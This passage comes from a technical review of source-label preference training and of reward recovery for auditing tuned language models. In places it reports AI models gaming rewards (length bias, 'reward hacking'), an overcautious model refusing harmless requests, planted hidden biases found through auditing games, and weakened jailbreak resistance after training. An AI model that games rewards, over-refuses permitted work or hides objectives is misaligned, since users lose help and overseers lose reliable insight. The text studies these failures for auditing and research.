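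This overlap is usually small when $d$ is large, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and $d$ is above 2,000, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% satisfy the condition. When the condition holds, the theorem implies that ordinary training on random batches improves the student with high probability, provided the batches are large enough, the steps are small and training stops in time.

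The improvement can be very small. If the errors of all three models are at right angles to one another, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy. With further training it turns towards $v$ itself, and its accuracy eventually drops to about 57%, lower than either teacher's.

Teachers that make similar mistakes are more useful, because the mistakes partly cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. If the two teachers' errors are in exactly the same direction, the student reaches 85% with unlimited training. Two models from one family may well share many errors, but the theorem doesn't require shared errors, and nobody has shown that they account for the gains in language models. The theorem also doesn't explain the plateau in the Qwen experiments, since in logistic regression a wider gap keeps strengthening the signal.

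### Size ordering for reasoning models

The Tülu experiments covered a broad mix of tasks. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the idea on Nemotron-8B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. They compared two sets of preference pairs for mathematics problems. In one, DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote all the solutions, and a checker marked correct ones as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected. In the other, s1-7B's solutions were always marked as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected, without checking whether they were correct.

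DPO on either set improved the student by a similar amount. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen solutions improved the student with DeepSeek-R1's data but made it worse with s1-7B's. This matches the result for general language models, here in a setting where one wrong step can spoil an answer.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and replaced the chosen one with stronger models of up to 49 billion parameters. Mathematics scores barely improved as the gap between the two models widened, perhaps because the student was already good at mathematics. Scores on science and programming, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. When a language model scored the solutions for coherence between steps, the chosen models' average advantage over s1-3B grew from 0.96 to 2.08 points on a five-point scale.

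Most surprisingly, pairs written by a single model improved the student even when the incorrect solution was preferred to the correct one. Lee and colleagues used Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems to build all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers. Every combination raised the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, and preferring correct to incorrect solutions worked best.

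The experiment doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Incorrect solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so preferring them should have hurt the student if quality were the main signal. If two correct solutions come from the same model and nothing besides correctness determined their order, the chosen and rejected solutions should have the same distribution, and ideal DPO would leave the student unchanged. Some of the gain may therefore be a side effect of training on such solutions, regardless of which ones are preferred. By contrast, reversing the labels did lower the average in the Llama experiment by Geng and colleagues.

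Some pairs are also more useful for training than others. From 16,500 pairs that preferred s1-32B to s1-3B, Lee and colleagues selected those with the largest gaps in the judge's scores. Training on 5,000 selected pairs gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them. Step-to-step coherence was the most reliable measure for choosing pairs. Selecting pairs this way saves training time but requires a judge, which size labels were meant to replace.

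### Combining several pairs of models

Model families may differ from one another, so an engineer might hope to learn from several at once. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, with Qwen3-8B as the student. They used three pairs of weaker models for reasoning tasks and four for search tasks, in which the model looks up information over several steps. In each pair, they labeled the larger model's replies as preferred.

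Training on the pairs one after another made the student worse. Mixing them in one dataset improved it less than training on the best single pair alone. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a separate adapter for each pair, then merged the adapters. An adapter is a small set of changes to a network's weights that leaves the original weights as they are.

Their merging method, geometric alignment merging, works on one weight matrix at a time:

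1. Split each adapter's change into a set of input directions, a set of output directions and a small matrix that links them.
2. Rotate each adapter's directions to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible. Adjust the linking matrix so that the adapter's overall effect stays the same.
3. Average the input directions, the output directions and the linking matrices separately, and multiply the averages to get one merged change.

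Without the rotation, two adapters could describe similar changes in different coordinates, and parts of them could cancel in the average.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
| Two pairs, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| All pairs mixed together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| All adapters, plain average | 76.5 | 56.9 |
| All adapters, aligned average | 79.3 | 58.0 |

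The aligned average scored 6.8 points higher than the untrained student on reasoning and 7.3 points higher on search. It beat the best single pair by 2.1 points on reasoning and 4.3 on search. Training for longer on the best single pair reached only 54.1 on search, so extra training doesn't explain the result there. Even a plain average reached 56.9 on search, so most of the benefit came from training the adapters separately. On reasoning, the plain average fell below the best single pair, so the alignment mattered more.

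Results for two of the search adapters suggest that merging helps a student combine different search behaviors. One adapter came from Search-R1, a family of models trained to use a search engine. In 89% of cases, the student with this adapter adjusted its searches to what it found, but it verified information in only 5%. The student with the adapter from the Qwen3 pair adjusted its searches in 15% of cases and verified information in 76%. The merged student did both fairly often, at 57% and 61%.

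In the search experiments, Sun and colleagues supplemented the source labels in two ways. DPO had reduced the share of correctly formatted replies from 97% to 83%, so they switched to a loss that also trains the student to imitate the chosen replies. They also removed chosen replies with formatting errors but kept rejected replies that had them. Training by imitation alone, with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies from the Qwen3 pair, left the student worse than before.

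### When the larger model is the wrong choice

A model can be better overall but worse at something important. Qwen 3B scored 57.6 on tests of resistance to being tricked into answering harmful requests, while the smaller Qwen 1.5B scored 71.1. Labels based on model size still marked Qwen 3B's replies as preferred. After Tülu-3-8B-SFT was trained on replies from this pair of models, its resistance score fell from 90.1 to 74.7, although it refused openly harmful requests as often as before.

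Geng and colleagues suspect that having the models in the wrong order on this one ability contributed to the drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because preferring Llama 3B over Llama 1B also lowered the student's resistance, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B was the more resistant of the two. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1. All these datasets used the same prompts, which may have given the student too few useful examples of resisting tricks.

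Preferring the larger model can also fail on the task the models were built for. ZeroSearch is a family of search models trained with a language model that imitates a search engine. Sun and colleagues found that preferring its 7B model to its 3B model lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test whose questions need several searches. They saw a similar failure with SSRL, another family that learns without a real search engine.

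Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the two ZeroSearch models practised with imitation search engines of different difficulty. The models would then differ in what they had adapted to as well as in skill, and the source labels would reward both differences. The team did not test this explanation and has no rule for predicting which pairs will help or combine well.

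## Recovering the objective of a tuned language model

Source labels can also help an auditor find out what reward a language model was tuned on. The auditor treats the tuned model's replies as demonstrations, as in IRL, and trains a reward model to score them above the baseline's replies to the same prompts. The resulting reward model is an estimate of the training reward.

To test such estimates, researchers tune a model on a reward they choose, run the algorithm without giving it that reward, and compare the recovered reward with the original. They can compare the two rewards' scores directly, or tune the baseline on the recovered reward and see whether the new model behaves like the first tuned model.

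### Detoxified models and a margin loss

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues studied two Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used reinforcement learning to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. Their IRL step freezes a network and trains one linear layer on top, which turns the network's hidden representation of a text into a reward. If $x$ is the reward of the preferred text minus the reward of the other, the loss is

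$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \max(-x,\, -2x).$$

With a penalty factor of 2, ranking a pair correctly by 3 points adds −3 to the loss, and ranking it wrongly by 3 points adds 6. In the main experiment, the team raised the factor to 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one, and required a minimum margin. The formula as written has no minimum, because once the average loss is negative, doubling every weight makes the loss twice as negative. The scale of the recovered reward therefore depends on such settings and on when training stops.

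In a small demonstration, the 70-million-parameter model completed sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]". Before reinforcement learning it produced 151 toxic adjectives and 217 non-toxic ones, and afterwards it produced no toxic adjectives and 499 non-toxic ones. The team paired the tuned model's non-toxic outputs with the baseline's toxic ones, and the reward recovered from these pairs separated toxic from non-toxic adjectives with 75% precision and 90% recall. Choosing the pairs this way requires knowing that the objective concerned toxicity, which is what an auditor would be trying to find out.

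The paper describes a method in which the tuned model and the baseline write the pairs, but its description of the data shows that the training pairs in the main experiment were labelled sentences from Jigsaw, a public dataset of online comments. The training set held 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences, and each round of training used 50 of each. On 500 other Jigsaw sentences, the reported accuracy was 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The error rates in the paper's appendix imply lower accuracy. The smaller model's reward recognised 99% of non-toxic sentences but only 50% of toxic ones, an average of about 75%, and the larger model's figures average about 85%.

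A linear layer trained on labelled sentences can learn to recognise toxicity regardless of the reward used to tune the language model. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the training reward on only 72% of the test sentences. Where the two disagreed, the recovered reward matched the human labels slightly more often. The recovered reward is therefore a decent toxicity classifier, but a faithful copy of the training reward would have made the same mistakes.

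Joselowitz and colleagues also ran IRL on text from models whose tuning had failed. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified every test sentence as non-toxic, which gives 50% accuracy. The reward recovered from the larger model identified only 18% of toxic sentences. The tuning had barely changed how toxic the text was, so IRL had little difference to learn from. The team suggests using IRL to diagnose poor tuning, but measuring the toxicity of the outputs would reveal the same failure with less work. The comparison with the successful runs is also unclear, because those used clean labelled sentences instead of generated text.

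Saving the reward after each of 60 training passes gave 60 different reward models. Eight of them had similarly high accuracy for the smaller model, but some gave toxic text strongly negative scores and others gave non-toxic text strongly positive ones. The team sees these as different human preferences that a developer could choose between. But part of the difference may just be an added constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy.

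Tuning the smaller model again on a recovered reward cut the share of toxic continuations from 12.4% to 6.2%, while the original reward cut it to 6.7%. For the larger model, both rewards lowered the share only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%.

### One tuned reply among several baseline replies

Contrastive IRL, which Beigi and colleagues developed for IR3, takes one reply from the tuned model and $K$ from the baseline for each prompt $x$, and trains a network to pick out the tuned model's reply. It needs only samples from the two models, so it also works when an auditor can't read their probabilities.

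The method assumes that the tuned policy is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. If reply $y_i$ came from the tuned model and the others came from the baseline, the probability of the whole set is

$$\pi(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j \neq i}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\prod_{j=0}^{K}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x).$$

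The product on the right now covers every reply in the set, so it is the same whichever reply came from the tuned model. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Each reply is equally likely beforehand to be the tuned one, so Bayes' rule divides the expression for $y_i$ by the sum of the same expression over all the replies, and both common factors cancel:

$$\Pr(y_i \text{ is the tuned reply}) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} e^{R(x,y_j)/\beta}}.$$

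The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the reply that came from the tuned model. The cancellation makes training feasible, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible reply and can't be computed in practice. With $K = 1$, the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on source labels.

In the earlier example, the short correct reply A, the long correct reply B and the wrong reply C have log-density ratios of 0, 0.92 and −1.39, whose exponentials are 1, 2.5 and 0.25. If a set with $K = 2$ contains one of each, B is the tuned reply with probability $2.5/3.75 = 67\%$, A with probability 27% and C with probability 7%.

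The network's output takes the place of $R/\beta$, so $\beta$ stays unknown, as it does with source-labelled pairs. Beigi and colleagues set it to 1 in their proof without comment. Copying the model doesn't require $\beta$, because in the ideal case, tuning the baseline on the recovered score with a KL coefficient of 1 reproduces the tuned policy. But without $\beta$, an auditor can't tell whether the developers rewarded a behaviour strongly or only penalised drift from the baseline weakly.

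### Tests against five known reward models

Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on each of five public reward models and tried to recover each one. They measured the rank correlation between the recovered and original scores, and how often both scores were higher for the same reply in a pair. They then tuned the baseline on the recovered reward and had GPT-4 compare the new model's replies with those of the original tuned model. A win rate of 50% would mean that GPT-4 rated neither model's replies better overall.

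| Training reward | Rank correlation | Agreement on pairs | New model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward model, but only one reaches that level in its table of results. ArmoRM, which combines several objectives, has the lowest correlation. This may mean composite rewards are harder to recover, though one case is weak evidence. The two rewards also agreed on about 91% of the replies in the top tenth, where a policy is most likely to exploit a flawed reward.

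These results are strong, but the loss leaves an unknown constant for each prompt, so a correlation that pools replies to different prompts depends partly on values that the training data don't determine. Measuring agreement separately for each prompt would avoid this.

A separate comparison used the same kind of data to copy the tuned model with other methods. One was imitation, which is supervised fine-tuning on the tuned model's replies. Another was DPO, which treats those replies as preferred to the baseline's.

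| Policy | Average training reward | Win rate against the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Contrastive IRL, then reinforcement learning | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

DPO closed 99% of the gap in reward between the baseline and the tuned model, and contrastive IRL closed 94%. DPO has an advantage at this task because with $\beta = 1$ its ideal solution on these pairs is the tuned model. Contrastive IRL has to fit a reward and then optimise it, and each step can add errors.

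Beigi and colleagues also report that the copies had a low KL divergence from the tuned model, 0.024 for contrastive IRL. That number is hard to interpret because the untuned baseline's divergence was only 0.046. Some divergences also have the decimal point in different places in the paper's text and tables, so the rewards and win rates are safer to rely on.

DPO's closer copy is less useful to an auditor because it is another language model whose objective is just as hard to read. The separate reward network can score any text, and Razin and colleagues found that scores from such networks generalize better to new wording than scores computed from a policy's probabilities.

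Using several baseline replies helped a little. The rank correlation rose from 0.86 with $K = 1$ to 0.89 with $K = 4$ and 0.90 with $K = 16$, but training with $K = 16$ took about four times as long as with $K = 4$. The amount of data mattered more. The correlation was 0.79 with comparisons from 5,000 prompts and levelled off at 0.89 from 50,000 prompts. With enough data, ordinary source-labelled pairs therefore recover most of what this method recovers.

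The team looked for reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state with a few features from a large dictionary, to split each recovered reward score into a sum of feature contributions. They then flagged features that contributed unusually large amounts on known examples of hacking. In a model biased towards long answers, 22 features stood out, with themes such as restatement and unnecessary caveats. Penalising the flagged features in an overcautious model cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The diagnosis requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it explains a problem that someone has already noticed.

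### A distribution over possible rewards

An auditor who recovers one reward doesn't know how many others would have fitted equally well. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead. The reward is a weighted sum of text features, $R_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$, where $\phi$ averages a frozen language model's hidden representations. Each weight starts with a bell curve centred on zero. Every pair of a tuned reply $y^+$ and a baseline reply $y^-$ then shifts the distribution towards weights that make

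$$\sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta \cdot (\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-))\big)$$

large, where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. This is the Bradley–Terry model again. The exact distribution has no simple formula, so the method approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight. The data arrive in five rounds, and each round starts from the distribution that the previous one produced.

Bou and colleagues tested this on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, most of them tuned with a toxicity classifier as the reward. The recovered reward identified the tuned model's reply in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for the 8-billion-parameter one. For Llama models tuned to be helpful, it did so in about 73% of pairs at both sizes. The highest achievable percentage is unknown but below 100%, because the tuned model and the baseline can write similar replies. In the three-reply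 example, even a perfectly accurate score identifies the source only 80% of the time.

The paper measures the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after five. The drop looks large because the determinant multiplies the variances of all the weights. If the features are that model's 2,048 hidden dimensions, the typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%.

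Narrowing is also weaker evidence than it seems. With exact Bayesian inference, splitting a dataset into rounds gives the same final distribution as using it all at once, so the narrowing must come from extra data or from the approximation. If no weighted sum of these features matches the true reward, the distribution still narrows around whichever wrong reward fits the data best.

The variance of the recovered reward can also flag text on which that reward is unreliable. The team inserted irrelevant keywords and tried to detect the affected outputs. They measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random affected output above a random clean one. The variance scored 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity classifier scored below 0.6, close to guessing.

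For a linear reward, however, the variance of a text's score is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \phi_i(y)^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $i$. This variance must grow as the features move away from their average, which explains most of the 0.989 correlation the paper reports between variance and distance from the training data. The variance can therefore help detect unfamiliar text, but a misleading cue that is common in the training pairs might not raise it.

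The 1-billion-parameter Llama baseline learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" when it was tuned on the reward recovered in the first round. Rewards from the second round onwards produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did. However, the rewards from single-round and five-round inference had almost the same accuracy on pairs, at 76.0% and 75.2%. Accuracy on pairs may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a reward will fail once a policy starts to optimise it.

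### Extra weight on the pairs that the reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on pairs that the recovered reward misranks or nearly ties. They generated 20,000 pairs for each of several detoxified models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, using prompts likely to draw toxic replies. Their reward is the sum of two parts, one trained on every pair and the other trained only on the difficult pairs, which must meet a stricter standard, such as a larger margin between the two scores.

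The method can find difficult pairs by looking for small or negative gaps between the scores, or by using toxicity labels to find texts that the reward scores incorrectly. An auditor who doesn't know the objective could use only the first approach.

Patel and colleagues prove that fewer rewards meet the stricter standard, and they conclude that it reduces ambiguity. But any added constraint does this, even a wrong one. With source labels, some pairs should be hard to fit, because the tuned model sometimes writes the more toxic reply. Those pairs keep the gaps between scores the right size, so forcing a fit can distort the reward.

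The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model fit this concern. The last column measures the distance between the recovered and training rewards, ignoring differences in scale or by an added constant. Zero means a perfect match and 2 is the maximum. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Method | F1 | AUROC | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin loss | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
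| Maximum entropy loss | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin loss, difficult pairs found with labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy loss, difficult pairs found with labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin loss, difficult pairs found from score gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy loss, difficult pairs found from score gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The versions that need no labels had the highest F1 scores but were furthest from the training reward. According to the paper's text, their distance was the smallest, but its table shows it was the largest. Widening the reward gap between nearly tied replies may improve classification while misrepresenting how much better one reply is than another.

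A recovered reward can still be useful for training. When the team tuned a 360-million-parameter model on rewards from the new method, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the original reward. This evidence favors the new method over standard IRL for making a model less toxic, but an auditor trying to identify the original reward would care more about the distance, and on that measure the label-free versions did worse than standard IRL.

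### When the training reward is unknown

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the training reward and used that knowledge to choose prompts that would draw toxic replies from a model tuned against toxicity. Patel and colleagues varied the share of pairs in which the baseline's reply was toxic and the tuned model's was not. When such pairs were scarce, every method recovered the reward less accurately, and their own method could do worse than standard IRL. An auditor looking for an unknown objective can't know which prompts would bring it out.

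Without the training reward, the auditor also can't calculate how well the recovered reward correlates with it. Two checks remain: using the recovered reward to predict which model wrote a new reply, and tuning the baseline on that reward. Both test whether the reward explains how the two models differ on the prompts used, so a reward that merely fits the tuned model's behaviour, including changes that nobody rewarded, can pass both. If a behaviour appears only in rare situations, the sampled replies may not include it, and neither check would then reveal the omission.

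Blind tests come closer to a real audit. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) describe auditing games in which teams had to uncover hidden biases that a model had learned from flawed reward models. There were 52 biases, and some teams failed even after tens of hours. The paper also cites an argument by Minder and co-authors that narrowly tuned models are unrealistically easy to diagnose. Models tuned only to avoid toxic text are narrow in this sense, so success with them is weak evidence that a method will work on a model tuned for many purposes.

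Kocher and colleagues propose a method that compares the tuned model with the baseline without fitting a reward. It runs both models over ordinary web text, subtracts the baseline's logit from the tuned model's for every possible next token, and counts how often each token is among those with the largest increases. At any one position, the difference in logits equals the token's log-density ratio plus a constant, so the method in effect ranks tokens by their log-density ratios. For example, a model tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher probability even in unrelated text.

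One pass of this method on a model with planted biases found tokens related to about a third of the biases, with no prior guess about what to look for. None of the reward-recovery experiments above includes a comparable search for unknown objectives. But the method needs both models' logits, and its output is a list of words that someone has to interpret.

A developer can do more because they have the reward and the intermediate versions of the model. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use both to describe a reward in plain language. One language model reads replies from successive versions and proposes an objective such as conciseness, and another scores the replies on it. The algorithm keeps the objective that best explains the reward, then repeats the search on prompts where the explanation is still poor. On popular public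 reward models, the resulting lists of objectives captured over 90% of the reward's behaviour. In a case study on safety training, the method uncovered a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts. An outside auditor could use a recovered reward in place of the real one, but any errors in the recovered reward would then carry over into the description.

Some auditors won't have the baseline, since companies often release only the tuned model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI by fixing the possible objectives in advance. They asked each model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They inferred from the answers how much weight the model put on being informative, being kind and appearing to have a particular balance of the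 two. The method can only divide the weight among these three goals, so it would miss any other objective.

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights in open models during preference training. The starting model appeared to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or training algorithm did. An objective inferred from a tuned model alone may therefore mostly reflect the model's earlier training. Comparing the tuned model with its baseline removes that influence but also hides any objective the baseline already had.

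## Errors and biases that source labels introduce

A source label always correctly identifies which policy produced a reply, but it can mark the worse reply as better. Even when it marks the right reply, the reason may be unrelated to quality, such as length. Training passes both problems on to the reward model or the new policy.

### Prompts where the preferred policy is worse

A policy that is better on average still writes the worse reply to some prompts. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o compare replies from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, it agreed with the labels favoring the larger model on 80.5% of pairs. But GPT-4o is an imperfect standard, and they cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time.

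Sun and colleagues checked their size labels against gold answers (answers known to be correct). This check works only for pairs in which exactly one of the two replies is correct, which was true of about a fifth of the pairs.

| Task | Larger model's lead in correct answers | Pairs that gold answers can order | Correct labels among those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (four pairs of models) | 13.8–16.3 points | 17.6–21.3% | 84.5–89.1% |
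| Reasoning (three pairs of models) | 6.3–7.7 points | 18.8–23.6% | 66.3–66.8% |

Size labels can have an accuracy of only 66% even when the larger model is better at every problem, if the two models are similar in skill. Suppose the larger model solves each problem 80% of the time and the smaller one 67%. Only the larger model is right in $0.80 \times 0.33 = 26.4\%$ of pairs, and only the smaller one in $0.67 \times 0.20 = 13.4\%$. Gold answers can order only these pairs, and the size label is correct in 66% of them. For any two success rates, this share is above half exactly when the larger model's rate is higher.

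Errors like these fall randomly across prompts and mostly preserve the ranking. If the better reply wins a share $q$ of its comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model's best-fitting score gap is $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. The gap is 2.94 when 95% of labels are correct, 1.42 at 80.5% and 0.66 at 66%, so the errors shrink it without changing its sign. Even at 66%, a random sample of 100 pairs has a more than 99.9% chance of having mostly correct labels.

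Errors concentrated on one kind of prompt are more harmful. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary and 10% try to trick the model into a harmful answer. The labels are correct for 85% of ordinary pairs but only 40% of trick pairs, so overall accuracy is again 80.5%. The score gap is 1.73 on ordinary prompts and −0.41 on trick prompts, where the worse reply scores higher. More data makes this reversal more certain. The worse reply gets most of the labels about 97% of the time with 100 trick pairs, and almost always with 1,000.

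A more capable reward model doesn't solve the problem, because a model that recognises trick prompts can learn the reversed ranking for them. A crude model that can't recognise them might apply the overall gap of 1.42 to every prompt and rank the replies correctly.

After training on the Qwen pairs, the student became less resistant to jailbreak prompts, which partly fits this pattern. On the Do-Anything-Now test, the preferred 3B model was less resistant than the 1.5B model (49.0 against 77.7), and training lowered the student's score from 87.7 to 62.3. But on WildJailbreakTest, the 3B model was slightly more resistant (56.0 against 53.6), and the student's score still fell from 86.6 to 78.8.

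Engineers can look for concentrated errors by comparing the two policies separately on each kind of prompt. They can then drop or reverse the labels for the kinds where the usually better policy does worse. This requires some trusted judgements for every kind of prompt, and someone has to think of kinds that separate the errors from the correct labels.

### Relabelling and filtering pairs

A judge that reads every pair can correct both scattered and concentrated errors if it is reliable on those prompts. GPT-4o disagreed with a fifth of the Qwen size labels, or roughly 52,000 of 265,000 pairs. Changing those labels did not improve the student's average, which was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with size labels. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels did better on a test of truthfulness (62.4 against 57.7) and worse on competition mathematics (40.6 against 42.6). The difference in averages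 is too small to show that size labels are better, but the lack of improvement suggests that most of the disagreements were scattered, or that GPT-4o made new errors as it corrected old ones.

GPT-4o's labels probably introduced a bias towards length. The student trained on them did noticeably worse than the student trained on size labels on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test that adjusts scores for reply length. Its replies to the test's prompts were also about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of language-model judges to prefer longer replies.

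Filtering removes doubtful pairs instead of relabelling them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to flag pairs whose labels may be wrong, and keeps pairs with good prompts and a consistent order. Lee and colleagues also filter, by keeping the pairs with the largest quality gaps.

Filtering out wrong labels can remove the information about how much better one reply is than another. If a filter deleted every wrong label, the best-fitting gap between scores would be infinite, as in the three-reply example, so the scores would give only the order of the replies. A perfect filter would also delete 60% of the trick pairs in the example above, leaving the least data on the kind of pair that was mislabeled most often.

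*RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model on judged preferences and deliberately keeps difficult pairs. It reserves 5,000 of them for reinforcement learning, choosing pairs that an earlier version of the reward model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. A filter that kept only clear-cut pairs would probably remove many of these.

### Length, format and other consistent differences

Source labels reward anything that the preferred policy does more often than the other policy. In the three-reply example, this gave a long correct answer a higher score than a short correct one. To test how far such a preference can shift a model's behavior, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on replies with different numbers of bold headings.

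| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on replies with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on replies with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both replies with 3 headings | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs in which the preferred reply had three headings and the rejected reply had two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. No pair included a reply with too many headings, so nothing in the data indicated where to stop. Supervised fine-tuning on the three-heading replies moved the model towards three headings, whereas DPO amplified the difference between three and two.

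In this experiment, more headings was the intended goal. With source labels, a difference that nobody chose could have the same effect. The size-ordered pairs that Geng and colleagues used for their main experiments differed consistently in length:

| Pair | Preferred replies, average tokens | Rejected replies, average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 779 | 1,041 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 777 | 1,318 |
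| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 709 | 777 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 444 | 441 |

Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Training on size labels would then discourage repetition, which is useful, but it might also discourage long answers in general. When the researchers read through the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, they found cases where the larger model gave more detail or showed its working. The labels don't identify which of these differences made a reply better.

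One remedy is to match the style of the two replies. *RightDiff* describes a dataset called Code-Preference-Pairs, whose creators insert bugs into a program and pair the broken version with a corrected one. They also remove comments about the errors, which would reveal which version is preferred. *When Data is the Algorithm* used an independent reward model to check labels and found fewer questionable ones in this dataset than in others, perhaps because bugs are easier to recognise than differences in general writing quality.

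For ordinary replies, an engineer could keep only pairs of similar length and format. This stops the labels from directly rewarding length, but it also removes all comparisons between short and long replies, so their relative scores depend on how the reward model generalises. Matching also works only for features the engineer has thought of.

### A loss that can damage good behaviour

Some errors come from the training loss rather than the labels. In search experiments by Sun and colleagues, correct formatting fell from 97% to 83% under DPO, even though their method for building pairs allows formatting errors only in the rejected replies.

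This likely happens because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' log-density ratios. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred reply by 2 and that of the rejected reply by 5. The difference grows by 3, so the loss falls, but the preferred reply is now only 14% as likely as before. The lost probability goes to other replies, some of which may be badly formatted.

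Sun and colleagues instead used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which brought correct formatting back to 97%. Its loss includes a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred replies, which penalises any drop in their probability. This term also trains the student to imitate replies from a weaker model, so ORPO relies on the preference term to outweigh that effect.

### Flaws that both policies share

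Source labels contain no information about a flaw that both policies show equally often. Suppose each model invents a citation in 30% of its replies, regardless of what else the reply contains. In $0.30 \times 0.70 = 21\%$ of pairs, only the preferred reply has an invented citation, and in another 21% only the rejected reply has one. When just one reply has an invented citation, that reply is therefore preferred half the time, so the best-fitting score neither rewards nor penalises invented citations. Testing the reward model on more pairs from the same policies would not reveal the problem.

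Because of this cancellation, ideal DPO would leave the student's rate of inventing citations unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies would teach the student to invent them. But if the student already invents citations, these labels won't correct it.

Sun and colleagues report that both replies were usually wrong in the pairs that couldn't be ordered using gold answers. That is plausible for the search questions, which were difficult for all the models, but less so for the reasoning pairs, which came from the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The larger DeepSeek model scored 83.6% on GSM8K, so both replies may often have been right, or the automatic check may have missed correct answers.

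A preference between two wrong replies can still be useful if one is closer to the truth. Yao and co-authors, cited by Geng and colleagues, found that training on such pairs improved models on knowledge puzzles and biographies, and that labels from a GPT-4 judge worked best. But if both replies contain the same mistake, preferring one over the other doesn't teach the student that it is a mistake.

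Labels based on added noise can reward a flaw. If a demonstrator always takes the same wrong turn, adding random actions makes that turn less frequent. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise higher, so its labels favour the wrong turn.

Correcting a flaw that both policies share requires information from outside them. Gold answers can show that both replies are wrong, and a third policy without the flaw can supply better replies to prefer. A judge who only picks the better of the two replies may not help, because a flawed reply still becomes the preferred one.

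### Policies that are too easy to tell apart

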